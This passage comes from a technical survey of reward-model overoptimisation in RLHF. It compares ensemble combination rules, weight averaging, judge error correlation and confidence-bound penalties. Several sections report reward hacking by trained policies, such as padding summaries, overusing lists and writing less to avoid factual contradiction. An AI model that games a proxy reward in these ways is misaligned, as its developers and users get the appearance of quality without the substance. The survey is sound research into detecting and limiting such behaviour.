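The overestimate has little effect on the exact formula, because e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 in 10²², adds practically nothing to the average. Replacing the 50 with a billion would still give 1.22. The variance, by contrast, grows with the square of the error. The approximation also assumes that p is symmetric, so a score far above the others implies that the reward could be equally far below them. With a normal p of the same mean and variance, the adversary's distribution would centre on a reward of −469, although no model gave the response less than 1.

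If j of the K models overestimate a response, by any amount, the exact effective reward rises by at most β log[K/(K − j)]. The response's weight in the optimal policy then rises by a factor of at most K/(K − j), for any β. With five models, this limit is 1.25 if one overestimates and 5 if four do. The variance penalty has no such limit, since a moderate error in one model can still raise the reward, and a small β can turn that rise into a very large increase in the response's weight.

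The exact formula also penalises good responses that one model overrates much less than the normal approximation does. For the scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 50 at β = 1, the exact formula gives 5.22 and the approximation gives −188.5.

Hahami and colleagues suggest adding the third and fourth cumulants when p is asymmetric but light-tailed. When one score is far from the rest, these extra terms can make the approximation worse. For scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50 with β = 1, the exact value is 1.22, but the totals after one, two, three and four terms are 10.8, −181, 1,701 and 164. The series converges for these scores only if β is above about 14.

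Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, find a similar contrast in a different problem. They estimate the mean of a non-negative quantity, such as revenue, from n independent observations, and require that the chance of overestimating it be small. One candidate estimate is the sample average minus a multiple of the sample's standard deviation. Suppose the allowed chance is 1%, and one of 100 observations is 1,000 while the others are close to zero. The outlier raises the average by 10 but the penalty by about 30, so the estimate is about −20, even though the quantity can't be negative.

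Van Parys and Zwart prove that with heavy-tailed data, the chance that this method seriously underestimates the mean falls only polynomially as n grows, whereas with an estimate based on a KL adversary it falls exponentially. Their adversary has a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty, and the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, so the theorem does not apply directly to the effective reward. It still supports the same criticism, that variance penalties overcompensate for high outliers.

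### Five scores are a small sample

Despite these problems, Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula depends on the lower tail of p and a few scores give little information about that tail. If p is normal with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, the true effective reward is 5 points below the mean. The lowest of five draws is on average only about 1.2 points below the mean, and the exact formula applied to those draws can't give a result lower than the lowest draw. It therefore understates the penalty considerably, while the normal approximation can extrapolate beyond the observed scores.

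However, the approximation needs an estimate of the variance, which Hahami and colleagues warn is also unreliable. With K models, the estimate's relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five models and 47% for ten. In the example with β = 0.1, the 5-point penalty would typically be wrong by about 3.5 points with five models. These figures assume normally distributed scores, and occasional extreme values would make the error larger.

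A larger sample does not necessarily solve the problem for the exact formula either. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou applied the same formula to insurance losses drawn from a known gamma distribution in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024). Even with 500 sampled losses, it significantly understated the risk for strongly risk-averse insurers, because rare large losses dominate the exponential and many samples of that size contain too few of them.

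### A heavy lower tail

The formula is robust to high outliers but not to low ones. For the scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and −45 with β = 1, the exact result is −43.4, so one model that underrates a good response can rule it out, as it can under the minimum. The normal approximation is even lower, at −255.

The exact result can't fall below the lowest score in an ensemble, but it has no lower bound for a continuous distribution with a heavy lower tail. Suppose the probability that the reward lies below −x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The mean is −1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so the normal approximation at β = 1 gives about −1.9. The exact result, again by calculation from the formula, is minus infinity for every β, because exp(x/β) grows faster than any power of x and so the average exponential is infinite. If every response had such a tail, every effective reward would be minus infinity and the formula could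 not rank the responses.

The adversary here exploits the same weakness of KL divergence as the catastrophic policies in the theorem on heavy-tailed reward, but lowers the average instead of raising it. By moving a tiny probability to extremely low rewards, it can lower the average without limit while barely increasing the KL divergence. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves a corresponding result for financial losses. If the tail of the original model is heavier than exponential, any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, allows alternatives with an infinite expected loss. For power-law tails, the paper recommends polynomial divergences, which are equivalent for this purpose to the Rényi divergence proposed as a replacement for the policy's KL penalty.

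Some light-tailed distributions cause the same failure when β is small. The gamma distribution that Sadana and colleagues used has an exponential tail with a scale of 0.24. If the reward were the negative of a loss with this distribution, the effective reward would be finite only for β above 0.24. Many KL coefficients used in training are lower.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

For heavy-tailed p, Hahami and colleagues recommend a penalty based on quantiles, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For rewards, the value at risk at the 5% level is the reward that draws from p fall below 5% of the time. CVaR is the average reward over that worst 5%. In the example with the tail 1/x³, the value at risk is −2.7 and the CVaR is −4.1. Both are finite because neither involves an exponential. CVaR requires only a finite average over the lower tail, and a quantile does not require even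 that.

CVaR, which averages a chosen share of the worst scores, also connects the mean and the minimum. With five equally weighted scores, averaging the worst 100% gives the mean, and the worst 20% is just the minimum. The worst 40% is the two lowest scores. Their average is 1 for the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50, so the overestimate has no effect. For 5, 5, 5, 5 and −45, it is −20, which is milder than the minimum but still a severe penalty for one model's mistake.

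Small ensembles limit this method too, because the worst 5% includes a whole score only if there are at least 20 models. For larger samples, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) shows that with light-tailed data, averaging the observed values beyond the estimated value at risk makes the chance of a given error fall exponentially with the sample size. With heavy-tailed data, the paper achieves this by discarding values beyond a slowly rising limit. Setting that limit requires a known bound on E[|X|ᵖ] for some p between 1 and 2, where X is the quantity measured. A developer would have to assume such a bound for a reward model's errors.

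A single model that predicts a whole distribution could replace a large ensemble. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Dorka (2024), who trained a reward model to predict quantiles and optimised the lower ones. The penalty then depends on the accuracy of those predictions, which is hardest to check in the tail.

### Two distributions with different tails

The distribution p describes uncertainty about the reward of one response. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues instead concerns the distribution of scores across all the responses the base policy might give. Either distribution can be heavy-tailed when the other is not.

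Suppose all five models are identical. Then p has no spread for any response, and the effective reward equals the shared score. If those scores follow a Pareto distribution across responses, the theorem applies in full. Conversely, p could have a heavy upper tail for every response while the effective rewards vary little across responses, because the pessimistic formula is largely insensitive to that tail.

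The formula therefore removes a heavy tail across responses only if the models disagree about the responses in that tail. With five models, the effective reward stays within 1.6β of their minimum, so if their errors are independent, enormous overestimates are about as rare as they are with the minimum. If all five models overestimate a response by the same amount, the effective reward is too high by that amount, whatever the value of β.

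## Errors that every model in an ensemble shares

No combination rule can remove an error that every model in the ensemble makes, so the value of an ensemble depends on how much its members' errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on human annotations instead of a gold model's labels. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but several kinds of reward hacking persisted even in the most diverse ones. Their conclusion about ensembles was less favourable than that of Coste and colleagues.

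### Equal accuracy, different scores

The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

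The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from comparisons between responses, and those for the third learned from pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

Eisenstein and colleagues optimised language models against these rewards with PPO, using five to seven KL coefficients per task. They also used best-of-n, with n up to 64 on the Reddit task and 32 on the dialogue task. Two models evaluated the results. T5-XXL, a larger reward model, was trained on the same data as the other reward models. PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that was not trained on those data, chose the better of two responses.

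The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples similar to the training data. Those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on dialogue and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

Their scores diverged much more on optimised responses. The next table shows the results when one 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of n responses and the others scored that response.

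| Scoring model | Reddit summaries (n = 64) | Dialogue (n = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| The model that made the choice | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Models with different pretraining | 2.35 | 1.96 |
| Average score without selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |

When a reward model selected Reddit summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points, but the score from models with different pretraining rose by only 1.68. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the selecting model or its pretraining. This share was about a fifth with the smallest models, so larger models did not solve the problem. The other three-quarters may not be real improvement either, because an error shared by all 25 models would have raised all their scores.

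Given 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. During PPO on this task, the models' rankings of responses became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### Different pretraining against different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-model ensemble. Models in a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while models in a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best-of-n response beat one from the starting policy, according to T5-XXL. All the reward models had 3 billion parameters.

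| Combination rule | Summaries, fine-tuning | Summaries, pretraining | Dialogue, fine-tuning | Dialogue, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Single models won an average of 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Pretraining ensembles did better than fine-tuning ensembles under every rule for combining scores, and the plain mean did best in every column.

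Among pretraining ensembles, the minimum came last in five of the six combinations of task and model size. The exception was the smallest models on summaries, where it won 72.7% of the time and the mean won 72.1%. However, these are best-of-n results, and Coste and colleagues based their case for conservative rules mainly on PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues give no PPO results for the minimum. They did test subtracting the standard deviation under PPO, but it did not consistently improve on the mean.

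Experiments with PPO showed how far diversity helps. The next table gives the average scores from T5-XXL on the dialogue task for policies trained with the smallest reward models. Both ensembles combine rewards by taking the mean. A lower KL coefficient allows more optimisation.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
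| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble delayed the decline and made it much milder, but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, T5-XXL's scores for policies trained on pretraining ensembles did not show this decline. PaLM-2-Large's evaluations showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as policies moved away from the starting point. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors and overrated the same responses.

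### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the starting policy's responses and the training data. They measured these differences for policies trained on the mean score of a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models, and for policies trained on each member alone.

In the dialogue data, about 8% of the replies labellers preferred contained a list, as did about 8% of those they rejected. After PPO, the figure was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

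Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the training data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.

News summaries changed in the opposite direction, quickly becoming shorter and less likely to contain numbers when models were trained for factual consistency. This happened whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any single member. A summary that says very little is unlikely to contradict the article. On this task, ensembles brought only small gains, and varying the members' pretraining made little difference. The researchers suspect that every reward model gave high scores for writing less.

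The measurements cover only the mean, so they don't directly show what a disagreement penalty would have done. A penalty might have helped with lists, since the policies trained against two of the five members did not shift as far toward them. It would have had little disagreement to penalise on length, because every member rewarded it.

### Why agreement looks like confidence

We can split the error X of model i into a part C that all the models share and a part Eᵢ of its own:

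Uᵢ = V + C + Eᵢ.

Afrin and Shihab work out what an ensemble does to each part. Suppose C and the Eᵢ are independent with mean zero, and the Eᵢ have equal variance. For K models,

- variance of the mean score's error = Var(C) + Var(E)/K,
- expected variance of the scores around their mean = (K − 1)/K · Var(E).

If Var(C) and Var(E) are both 1, a single model's error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2 and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.01, but no number of models can bring it below 1. The second formula does not contain C, so disagreement between the models gives no information about the shared error.

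Afrin and Shihab prove that better statistics on the same scores cannot separate a shared error from true value. If a response has true value V and shared error C, each model gives it the same score as it would if the true value were V + C and the shared error were zero. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a checkable answer.

Disagreement between an ensemble's members measures how much the training data leave undetermined. The models all learn any preference that is clear in the comparisons, even if the labellers were wrong. If labellers tend to prefer longer summaries for no good reason, five models trained on their choices will all reward length, and their agreement will make the scores look reliable.

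The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The models may all have learned to reward a related feature, such as apparent thoroughness, and extended that reward to lists. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region, where all the reward models can extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

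If all the models in an ensemble make the same extreme error, their scores still agree, so no disagreement penalty reduces the error.

Conservative rules can even shift optimisation towards shared errors. Suppose one bad response gets 50 extra points from one model in five, and another gets 10 extra points from all five. Averaging the scores raises both responses by 10 points. Taking the minimum removes the first response's gain but leaves the second's at 10, which gives the shared error an advantage.

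The amount of damage depends on the tail of C. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overrates the response chosen by best-of-n by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, where v is a variance-like measure of the spread of the ensemble's error. With v = 1, the limit is 3.7 for n = 1,000 and 5.3 for n = 1 million. If the shared error instead exceeded x with probability 1/x², the largest of 1,000 errors would typically be around 32, and the largest of 1 million around 1,000.

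No study appears to have measured the tail of the shared error, though biases towards length and lists are probably moderate in size.

### Averaging the weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model and averages their weights into a single model, which takes less compute to run than a whole ensemble. The fine-tuning runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout, and can start from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run.

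Averaging weights works only because the models share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough for the average to be a working model. WARM therefore excludes diversity in pretraining, the kind that helped most in the T5 experiments. It also produces only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalise.

WARM reduces errors that only some runs make. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. To use the feature, a run needs both a detector for it and an output weight that turns the detection into reward. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of p. WARM averages the runs' parameters instead, which scales the detector and the output weight by p each, so the feature gets a weight of p². A quirk that one run in five learns therefore has a weight of 0.2 in an ordinary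 ensemble and 0.04 in WARM, but a bias that every run learns has a weight of 1 in both.

In one experiment, Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels. A model made by averaging two models' weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same two models, and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. This is good evidence that weight averaging protects against label noise, which different runs memorise differently.

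WARM also improved reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries. A policy trained on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the best result.

The language model that judged those comparisons had also labelled the training data. Any bias it had would have counted as quality, so the 79.4% is not evidence about biases in the labels. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too. WARM needs less computation than an ensemble and reduces the effect of label noise, but it leaves shared bias in place. This may be part of why its win rate eventually declined in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

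### Merging experts

*UMM-RM* proposes a reward model that starts as a mixture of experts, a network in which parallel versions of a layer, called experts, handle different inputs. The method copies each chosen layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One is always active, and a router selects two, four or six of the others for each token. After training on preferences, the method merges the experts into a single ordinary layer by taking a weighted average. The always-active expert has a weight of 0.75, and the method uses 1,000 comparisons from the training set to divide the remaining 0.25 among the other seven.

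The merged model ran as fast as a single reward model, whereas an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble.

In PPO experiments with 1.1-billion-parameter models, the new method with four or six selected experts generally reached higher gold scores than the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty and WARM. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the ensemble mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

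These results do not show that merging experts removes shared bias. All eight experts start from identical weights and learn from the same preference data. The always-active expert is supposed to learn preferences that hold across all kinds of instruction, so it would probably learn a general preference for length, and merging would keep that preference at a high weight. The gold model was trained on the same data and could share the bias, yet even its scores for the policies fell after peaking. Like WARM, the method mainly reduces computation, and any gain in robustness probably comes from averaging out individual experts' errors.

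### How correlated current models are

A more direct response to shared bias is to combine models from different developers. Several studies from 2026 measured how independent the errors of such models are, mostly with language models acting as judges. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of K judges into an effective number of independent judges:

K_eff = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

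The average of K errors with pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of K_eff independent errors. As K grows, K_eff approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, averaging even 1,000 judges reduces variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better response in pairs with known answers. The table shows results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

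| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies made fewer errors than the small models, but their errors overlapped more. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Each was wrong on only about 30 of the 400 pairs, so the correlation between their errors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. The correlation was 0.60 on a second dataset, about safety.

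Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors as a measure of difficulty, to adjust for the possibility that some pairs are hard for every model. The correlation among frontier models' errors on RewardBench hardly changed. Changing the prompt or the training seed did not remove shared errors either.

Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence, since the errors of frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. But weak judges make different errors partly because they make many more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best models.

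*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also found that models from different developers share many errors. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and to about 2.0 on preference pairs from RewardBench. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers contradicted the human majority. A disagreement penalty would have corrected none of these errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

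There is less evidence on reward models themselves. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four existing reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. However, they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that reference looks like an error shared by all four, so the true number may be higher. The choice of reference matters a good deal, since two candidates had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reward model.

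All these figures describe how often models err together, but give little information about how large their shared errors can become. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. These examples provide the outside evidence that the scores lack, but only for responses like those in the set, and an optimised policy may produce very different ones.

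## Lower confidence bounds on the reward

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between its members, but we can also use statistical theory to calculate it from the training data. The lower confidence bound then subtracts a margin from the estimated value, and the margin is wide where relevant comparisons are scarce. Suppose response A has an estimated value of 2 with a margin of 0.3, and response B has an estimated value of 4 with a margin of 3. The lower bounds are 1.7 for A and 1 for B, so a policy that maximises the bound chooses A, even though B has the higher estimate.

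Suppose the proxy reward U of every response y lies within a margin m(y) of its true value V. If y\* is the best response and ŷ is the one with the highest lower bound, then

V(ŷ) ≥ U(ŷ) − m(ŷ) ≥ U(y\*) − m(y\*) ≥ V(y\*) − 2m(y\*).

The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best response, however large the other responses' margins are. Maximising U alone does not guarantee this bound.

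### Where the fitted reward fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out this guarantee for reward models. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ(x, y), and that labellers choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The features φ could be the output of a language model's last hidden layer. The standard fit to the labellers' choices gives an estimate of the weights θ.

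A policy trained on the fitted reward can provably fail, however many comparisons the developer collects. The example given with the proof has one prompt, four responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between A and B and a single comparison between B and C. B is worse than C but wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, and n is large, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive. A then scores higher than D, and the policy picks A or B instead of D, for a loss of at least 1. More comparisons between A and B don't correct the mistake, because both responses have the first feature, so it cancels out. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

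The pessimistic version subtracts a margin from each policy's estimated reward. For a policy that always gives the same response, with features φ, the margin is

f · √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons and x is the difference between the two responses' features. Σ is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed, so the margin is small there. The factor f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. (A small multiple of the identity matrix, added to Σ, makes it invertible.)

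In the example, only one of the n comparisons concerns the first feature, so its entry in Σ is 1/n. This cancels the shrinking of f, so the margins of A and B stay wide as n grows. The second feature's entry is (n − 1)/n, so D's margin and the pessimistic policy's loss both shrink as 1/√n.

The guarantee requires √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), calculated from the best policy's average features, to be bounded. The comparisons therefore have to cover the features of good responses but can leave bad ones unexplored. If they don't cover the best policy, the theorem can be applied to a different reference policy, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

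Comparison data can cover the differences between responses well but the features of a single response badly. If one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), comparing them provides no information about the first feature, so both margins could be enormous even though that feature doesn't affect the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data, from all features. Centring the reward removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt in much the same way.

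The form of the theorem is more useful than the numbers it gives. The margin contains a factor of 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where every reward lies between −LB and LB. This factor is about 150 when LB = 5 and about 22,000 when LB = 10. It is so large because comparisons barely constrain large differences in reward.

Zhu and colleagues say that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for neural networks. They suggest approximations and treat the KL penalty as a form of pessimism. This view doesn't conflict with the result that a KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because their rewards are bounded.

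### A margin from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate a similar margin for an ordinary neural reward model. Their method, AdvPO, uses the model's last hidden state e, which a vector of weights w turns into a score. The uncertainty of that score is

b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data.

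A response whose hidden state resembles many in the training data has a small margin. For example, suppose λ = 1 and the hidden state has length 1. The margin is b if the hidden state is orthogonal to every hidden state in the data, and about b/100 if 10,000 training responses have exactly the same hidden state. The developer computes M⁻¹ only once, so this method takes much less computation than running several reward models.

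The margin and the score both grow in proportion to the length of the hidden state, so an enormous score that comes from an unusually long hidden state also has a larger margin. If the correct weights lie within the confidence region, this margin covers the error from the estimated weights, however heavy the tail of the scores is. This is an inference from the formula, and the theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network. The theorem also includes an additional constant error, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues drop because it is the same for every response.

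The matrix M may also overstate what the model has learned, because it adds up individual responses instead of differences between them. If every training pair consists of two long answers or two short ones, M will reflect plenty of data on length, even though no comparison shows whether people prefer long answers. Zhu and colleagues' Σ would show that the comparisons don't cover length.

AdvPO doesn't subtract a separate margin from each response. It trains the policy against the least favourable weights in the confidence region:

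max over π, min over w, of E_π[w · e] − E_ref[w · e] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the average score of reference responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. Let g be the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus that of the references. For the fitted weights ŵ, the minimum over w is

ŵ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the references on average, and it vanishes when the two averages coincide.

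AdvPO is less conservative than penalising each response separately. Suppose two responses differ from the references by equal amounts in opposite directions along a poorly covered feature. Separate margins would penalise both, but AdvPO imposes no penalty, because a weight that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount and so their average is not uncertain.

### AdvPO's experiments

Zhang, Ton and colleagues first tested the margin with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward model, using 13-billion-parameter reward models as the gold standard. They randomly mislabelled 30% of the training pairs and set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke overoptimisation. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and dialogue based on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As PPO widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the margin generally widened too. Disagreement among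 three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models didn't help. With AdvPO, the policy kept a high gold score and stayed closer to its starting point.

They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the final policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. If the result was a tie or the two verdicts conflicted, three people voted. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

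| Opponent | Dialogue, win–loss | Summaries, win–loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Same margin, applied to each response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Penalty on three 3B reward models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Penalty on a LoRA ensemble | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries came from the reference responses. AdvPO without references lost heavily to the full method, and giving PPO the same references narrowed AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16. With 100 prompts, a 16-point difference could be due to chance. Zhang, Ton and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on dialogue to its references, which varied in quality, while those for Reddit posts were good.

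In practice, AdvPO's b is a tuned penalty coefficient, like the λ in a variance penalty on an ensemble, and the margin in these experiments was not a confidence bound with a known risk. The researchers found it hard to choose the risk level in advance, so they tried four values of b² from 1 to 15. They kept the one that stabilised uncertainty late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

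### Learning a distribution of rewards

A reward model can also learn its own uncertainty by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses this approach to optimise the lower quantiles of the reward. To learn the 5% quantile, the standard loss penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount.

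*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) generalises the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward distribution for each response from ordinary comparisons. It derives each response's uncertainty from the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between reward distributions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Wider distributions overlap more, which makes it less certain which response is better. For example, two normal distributions with means 2 points apart have a coefficient of 0.61 if their standard deviations are 1, but 0.95 if they are 3. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts a penalty for this uncertainty from the reward. The paper reports the highest win rate among the methods it compared. The penalty delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it, as the policy improved for longer than with a standard reward model and then declined.

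*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward a product of two uncertain, non-negative vectors. One describes which factors are present in a response. The other is shared by all responses and gives each factor's contribution to the reward. Training favours solutions in which most factors are close to zero. This is meant to remove incidental features such as length or style, and the paper reports substantially less overoptimisation. However, nothing in the training pushes the model to remove a preference for length that the labellers share.

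A learned reward distribution can be wide because the model has seen little relevant data or because labellers disagree about a response. A lower confidence bound is appropriate only in the first case, where more data would narrow the distribution. When labellers disagree, the distribution stays wide even if the average preference is known precisely, so penalising that uncertainty discourages responses that divide opinion, whether or not they are good on average.

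### Heavy tails widen the margin

Labelling noise in comparisons is light-tailed, but when rewards are numbers such as daily profits, the margin depends strongly on the tail.

Suppose we average n noisy rewards with variance 1 for the same response. If the noise has tails as light as a normal distribution's, the average exceeds the true mean by more than √(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For 100 rewards, this margin is 0.30 when δ is 1% and 0.43 when δ is 0.01%. If we know only that the variance is finite, we have to use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a margin of 1/√(nδ). For the same 100 rewards, this margin is 1 when δ is 1% and 10 when δ is 0.01%.

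These wider margins reflect real errors in the average, not just a crude proof. Suppose the noise is 1,000 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, which gives a variance of about 1. In 100 draws, the 1,000 has about a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, and if it does, it raises the average by 10.

Optimisation needs the smaller risk because it picks the highest of many estimates. If each of 100 independent estimates has a 1% chance of being too high by more than its margin, there is a 63% chance that at least one is, and the search is likely to choose it. Keeping the total risk at 1% requires a risk of 0.01% per candidate for 100 candidates, and 0.0001% for 10,000. Reducing the risk per candidate from 1% to 0.0001% raises the margin only from 0.30 to 0.53 if the noise is light-tailed, but from 1 to 100 if the noise is assumed only to have finite variance.

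*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies this problem for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The agent adds the margin instead of subtracting it, because trying an uncertain option provides data that correct an overestimate. A policy trained on a fixed set of labels gets no such correction, so it should subtract the margin. Both uses need a small margin, which the paper obtains by replacing the plain average.

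The truncated mean counts observations whose size exceeds a limit as zero. For the t-th observation, the limit is √(ut/log(1/δ)), where u is a known bound on the average squared reward. Truncating at a limit L biases the mean by at most u/L, and because the remaining values can't exceed L, their fluctuations average out quickly. A lower limit reduces fluctuation but allows more bias, and the formula balances the two. Because the limit rises with t, large but real rewards eventually count, whereas a fixed cap would keep excluding them.

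The median of means divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. A single value of 1,000 distorts one block's average but hardly moves the median. The result is far off only if about half the block averages are wrong in the same direction.

The table gives the proven margins for 100 observations. The truncated-mean column assumes that the average squared reward is at most 1.

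| Risk per estimate | Plain mean, light tail | Plain mean, finite variance | Truncated mean | Median of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 1 | 0.86 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.43 | 10 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.53 | 100 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

At a risk δ of 1%, the truncated mean is slightly better than the plain mean, and the median of means is worse. At the smaller risks that selection requires, both are much better than the plain mean, because their margins grow with √log(1/δ) instead of 1/√δ.

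The truncated mean's margin depends on the average squared reward, which is a weakness when the scores have an arbitrary zero point. If we add 10 to every reward, the average squared reward rises from about 1 to about 101, and the margin becomes ten times as wide although the noise hasn't changed. The median of means doesn't have this problem, because its margin depends on the variance around the mean.

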